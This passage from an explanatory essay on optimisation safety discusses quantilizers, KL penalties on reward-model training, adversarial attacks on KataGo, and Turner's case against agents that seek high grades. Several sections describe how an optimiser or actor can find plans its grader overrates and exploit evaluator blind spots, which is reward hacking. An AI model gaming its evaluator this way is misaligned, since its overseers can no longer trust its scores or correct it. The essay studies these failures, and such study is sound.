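All the disasters are at the top of the ranking here, so the chance of picking one equals the bound. A smaller q leads to better picks among the ordinary candidates but makes picking a disaster more likely. The best value in this example is about 0.5%, and choosing it requires some idea of how common disasters are.

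Without any disasters, a quantilizer with q = 1% would average 1.88, compared with 3.10 for the best of 100,000 candidates. Getting the guarantee means accepting this lower average. Generating more candidates does not reduce the difference, because the quantilizer still chooses at random from the same top 1%.

Best-of-n with a small n gives similar protection. It makes any candidate at most n times as likely as before, so best-of-100 has the same 1% limit on disasters. In the example, best-of-100 averages 1.66, about the same as the quantilizer. Taylor proved that if all you know about the harm is a limit on its average under the trusted distribution, no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

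Chatbot developers who train against a reward model often use a different limit, a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. It applies to the average change, so it can allow a few rare responses to become far more likely. Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of response one time in a million, and training raises this to one time in 100. That kind of response is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. A quantilizer with q = 1% would let it appear at most once in 10,000 responses. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach very high scores under a KL penalty without any improvement in true value.

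### A bad trusted distribution

The quantilizer's bound is useful only if disasters are rare enough in the trusted distribution. If 2% of the trusted actions are disasters and they all score highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks a disaster every time. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is one possible source. A program can rank recorded human demonstrations by score and learn to imitate only the top fraction, which may improve on the average demonstration while staying fairly close to what people do.

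Critics on the Alignment Forum have questioned how much safety the random choice provides. One argued that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser that can describe its strategy with only log₂(1/q) bits, which is less than seven bits for q = 1%. On this view, the method is safe because it adds so little selection, and it would not make the system safer if dangerous strategies were easy to describe. Others replied that this depends on the trusted distribution. A random computer program and a random human action can carry very different risks, even if the quantilizer selects equally strongly in both cases.

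In a game, the risk also depends on whether the program applies q to each move or to whole plans for the game. If it applies q = 1% separately to each of 100 moves, and each move has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Applying q to whole plans limits the total risk to 100 times that of the trusted plans, but it also allows much less improvement, because the program selects from the top 1% only once instead of 100 times.

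### When an opponent chooses the position

These methods were easier to justify when only the program's own search was looking for high scores. Shrinkage relies on an average over the positions that usually arise, but an opponent can change which ones do. A blind spot that is rare in ordinary play hardly affects the correction, even though an adversary can make it come up in every game.

A pessimistic program is better protected if its lower bounds are valid in every position, including those an attacker chooses. Bounds estimated from an ensemble lack this guarantee, because an attacker can train against the whole ensemble until it finds positions that every member overrates. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) likewise argues that an AI system that checks another is more likely to fail if the main system trains directly on the checker's output than if the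 main system pursues a largely independent goal.

A quantilizer's bound is relative to the trusted moves in the current position, so it gives little protection if an opponent has already reached a position where most of those moves lose. Suppose a human amateur would rescue a ring of stones half the time. A quantilizer that ranks amateur moves by KataGo's scores could still never rescue it, because all the rescuing moves might fall outside the top 1%.

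Demski argues that adversarial Goodhart seems to call for some randomness, as in games where a predictable player loses. Randomness helps if the program is likely enough to choose a move that avoids the trap. It would help more against an opponent who relies on one exact reply than against the cyclic attack, which works against many different replies.

Testing the program with less search may also reveal little about an opponent. *Embedded Agency* notes that an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over. In adversarial training, the program at least faces an opponent that is looking for errors, although the repeated attacks on KataGo show how incomplete this training can be.

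### Turner's case against seeking high grades

In two essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Turner criticised a common design for AI agents in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, predicts how good they are. The actor searches only for plans with high grades. Since the grader will sometimes be wrong, the actor has as much reason to look for a plan the grader overrates as for a good plan, and the overrated plan may get a higher grade than any good plan could.

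Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One wants to work hard, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. At first, they behave alike. But the mother is attracted to the gym teacher, so she judges time spent near him too favourably. As the second child gets better at predicting her judgement, he works less and spends more time near the teacher. If he became clever enough, he would look for an argument that made her approve of him regardless of what he did.

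Turner thinks a simple goal does not solve the problem. In his view, a grader of plans to make diamonds would be as exploitable as a grader of plans to satisfy human values, because the plans can be long and varied enough to include something that misleads it. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor. He also doubted that Smith and Winkler's correction would be enough, since a very wide search could find the flaws in the prior.

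Turner objects to agents whose goal is a high grade, not to using a grader during training or to people grading a few ideas and choosing the best one. He would instead train an agent to care about the result itself, such as making diamonds, and to choose which plans are worth considering. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid thoughts that might mislead it. In his example, the child who wants to work hard notices that talk about a video game will distract him in class, so he walks away.

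The main reply is that training can go wrong in this design too. One critic imagined a child who learns to value difficult work instead of working hard, and who takes harder and harder courses while his grades fall. An agent rewarded for making diamonds might come to value other clear stones or pictures of diamonds. It would then pursue that value just as effectively as the actor pursues a high grade.

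The critic also doubted that the agent would stop exploiting errors in its own judgement. Suppose it really wants to make diamonds and finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. If it keeps looking for cheaper processes, it is in effect searching for mistakes in its idea of a diamond. Considering only two or three plans helps only if there is a reason to trust how the agent came up with them. A grader need not be perfect if this particular actor cannot exploit its errors.

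Turner answered that the two designs differ in how much error they can tolerate. If the actor searches all possible plans, one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result. An agent with slightly wrong values may still behave well, because it uses those values to guide its search and doesn't search for errors in them. Another commenter added that both designs can learn the wrong goal, but only the design with a grader also gives the actor a reason to fool it. The critic replied that the size of the errors matters more than the number of ways they can arise, and that one large error in the agent's values could be worse than two small ones.

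Another commenter thought that planning against a learned score is sometimes unavoidable, especially when an agent has no existing behaviour to copy and cannot practise enough by self-play. The commenter gave Go programs as an example of such agents that people can align.

Evidence from Go supports this reply only in part. KataGo plays the moves that its search ranks highest, and in ordinary games more search makes it stronger, so choosing by score does not always lead a program into its evaluator's worst errors. But KataGo's search can only try legal moves and does not learn which positions the value network misjudges, whereas the cyclic adversary does. Turner's actor would be more like the adversary, because it could get higher grades by learning how its grader fails. Turner expects the problem to be mild when an agent has only a small set of actions to choose from, so success in a board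 game is weak evidence about an agent that can write and carry out long plans.
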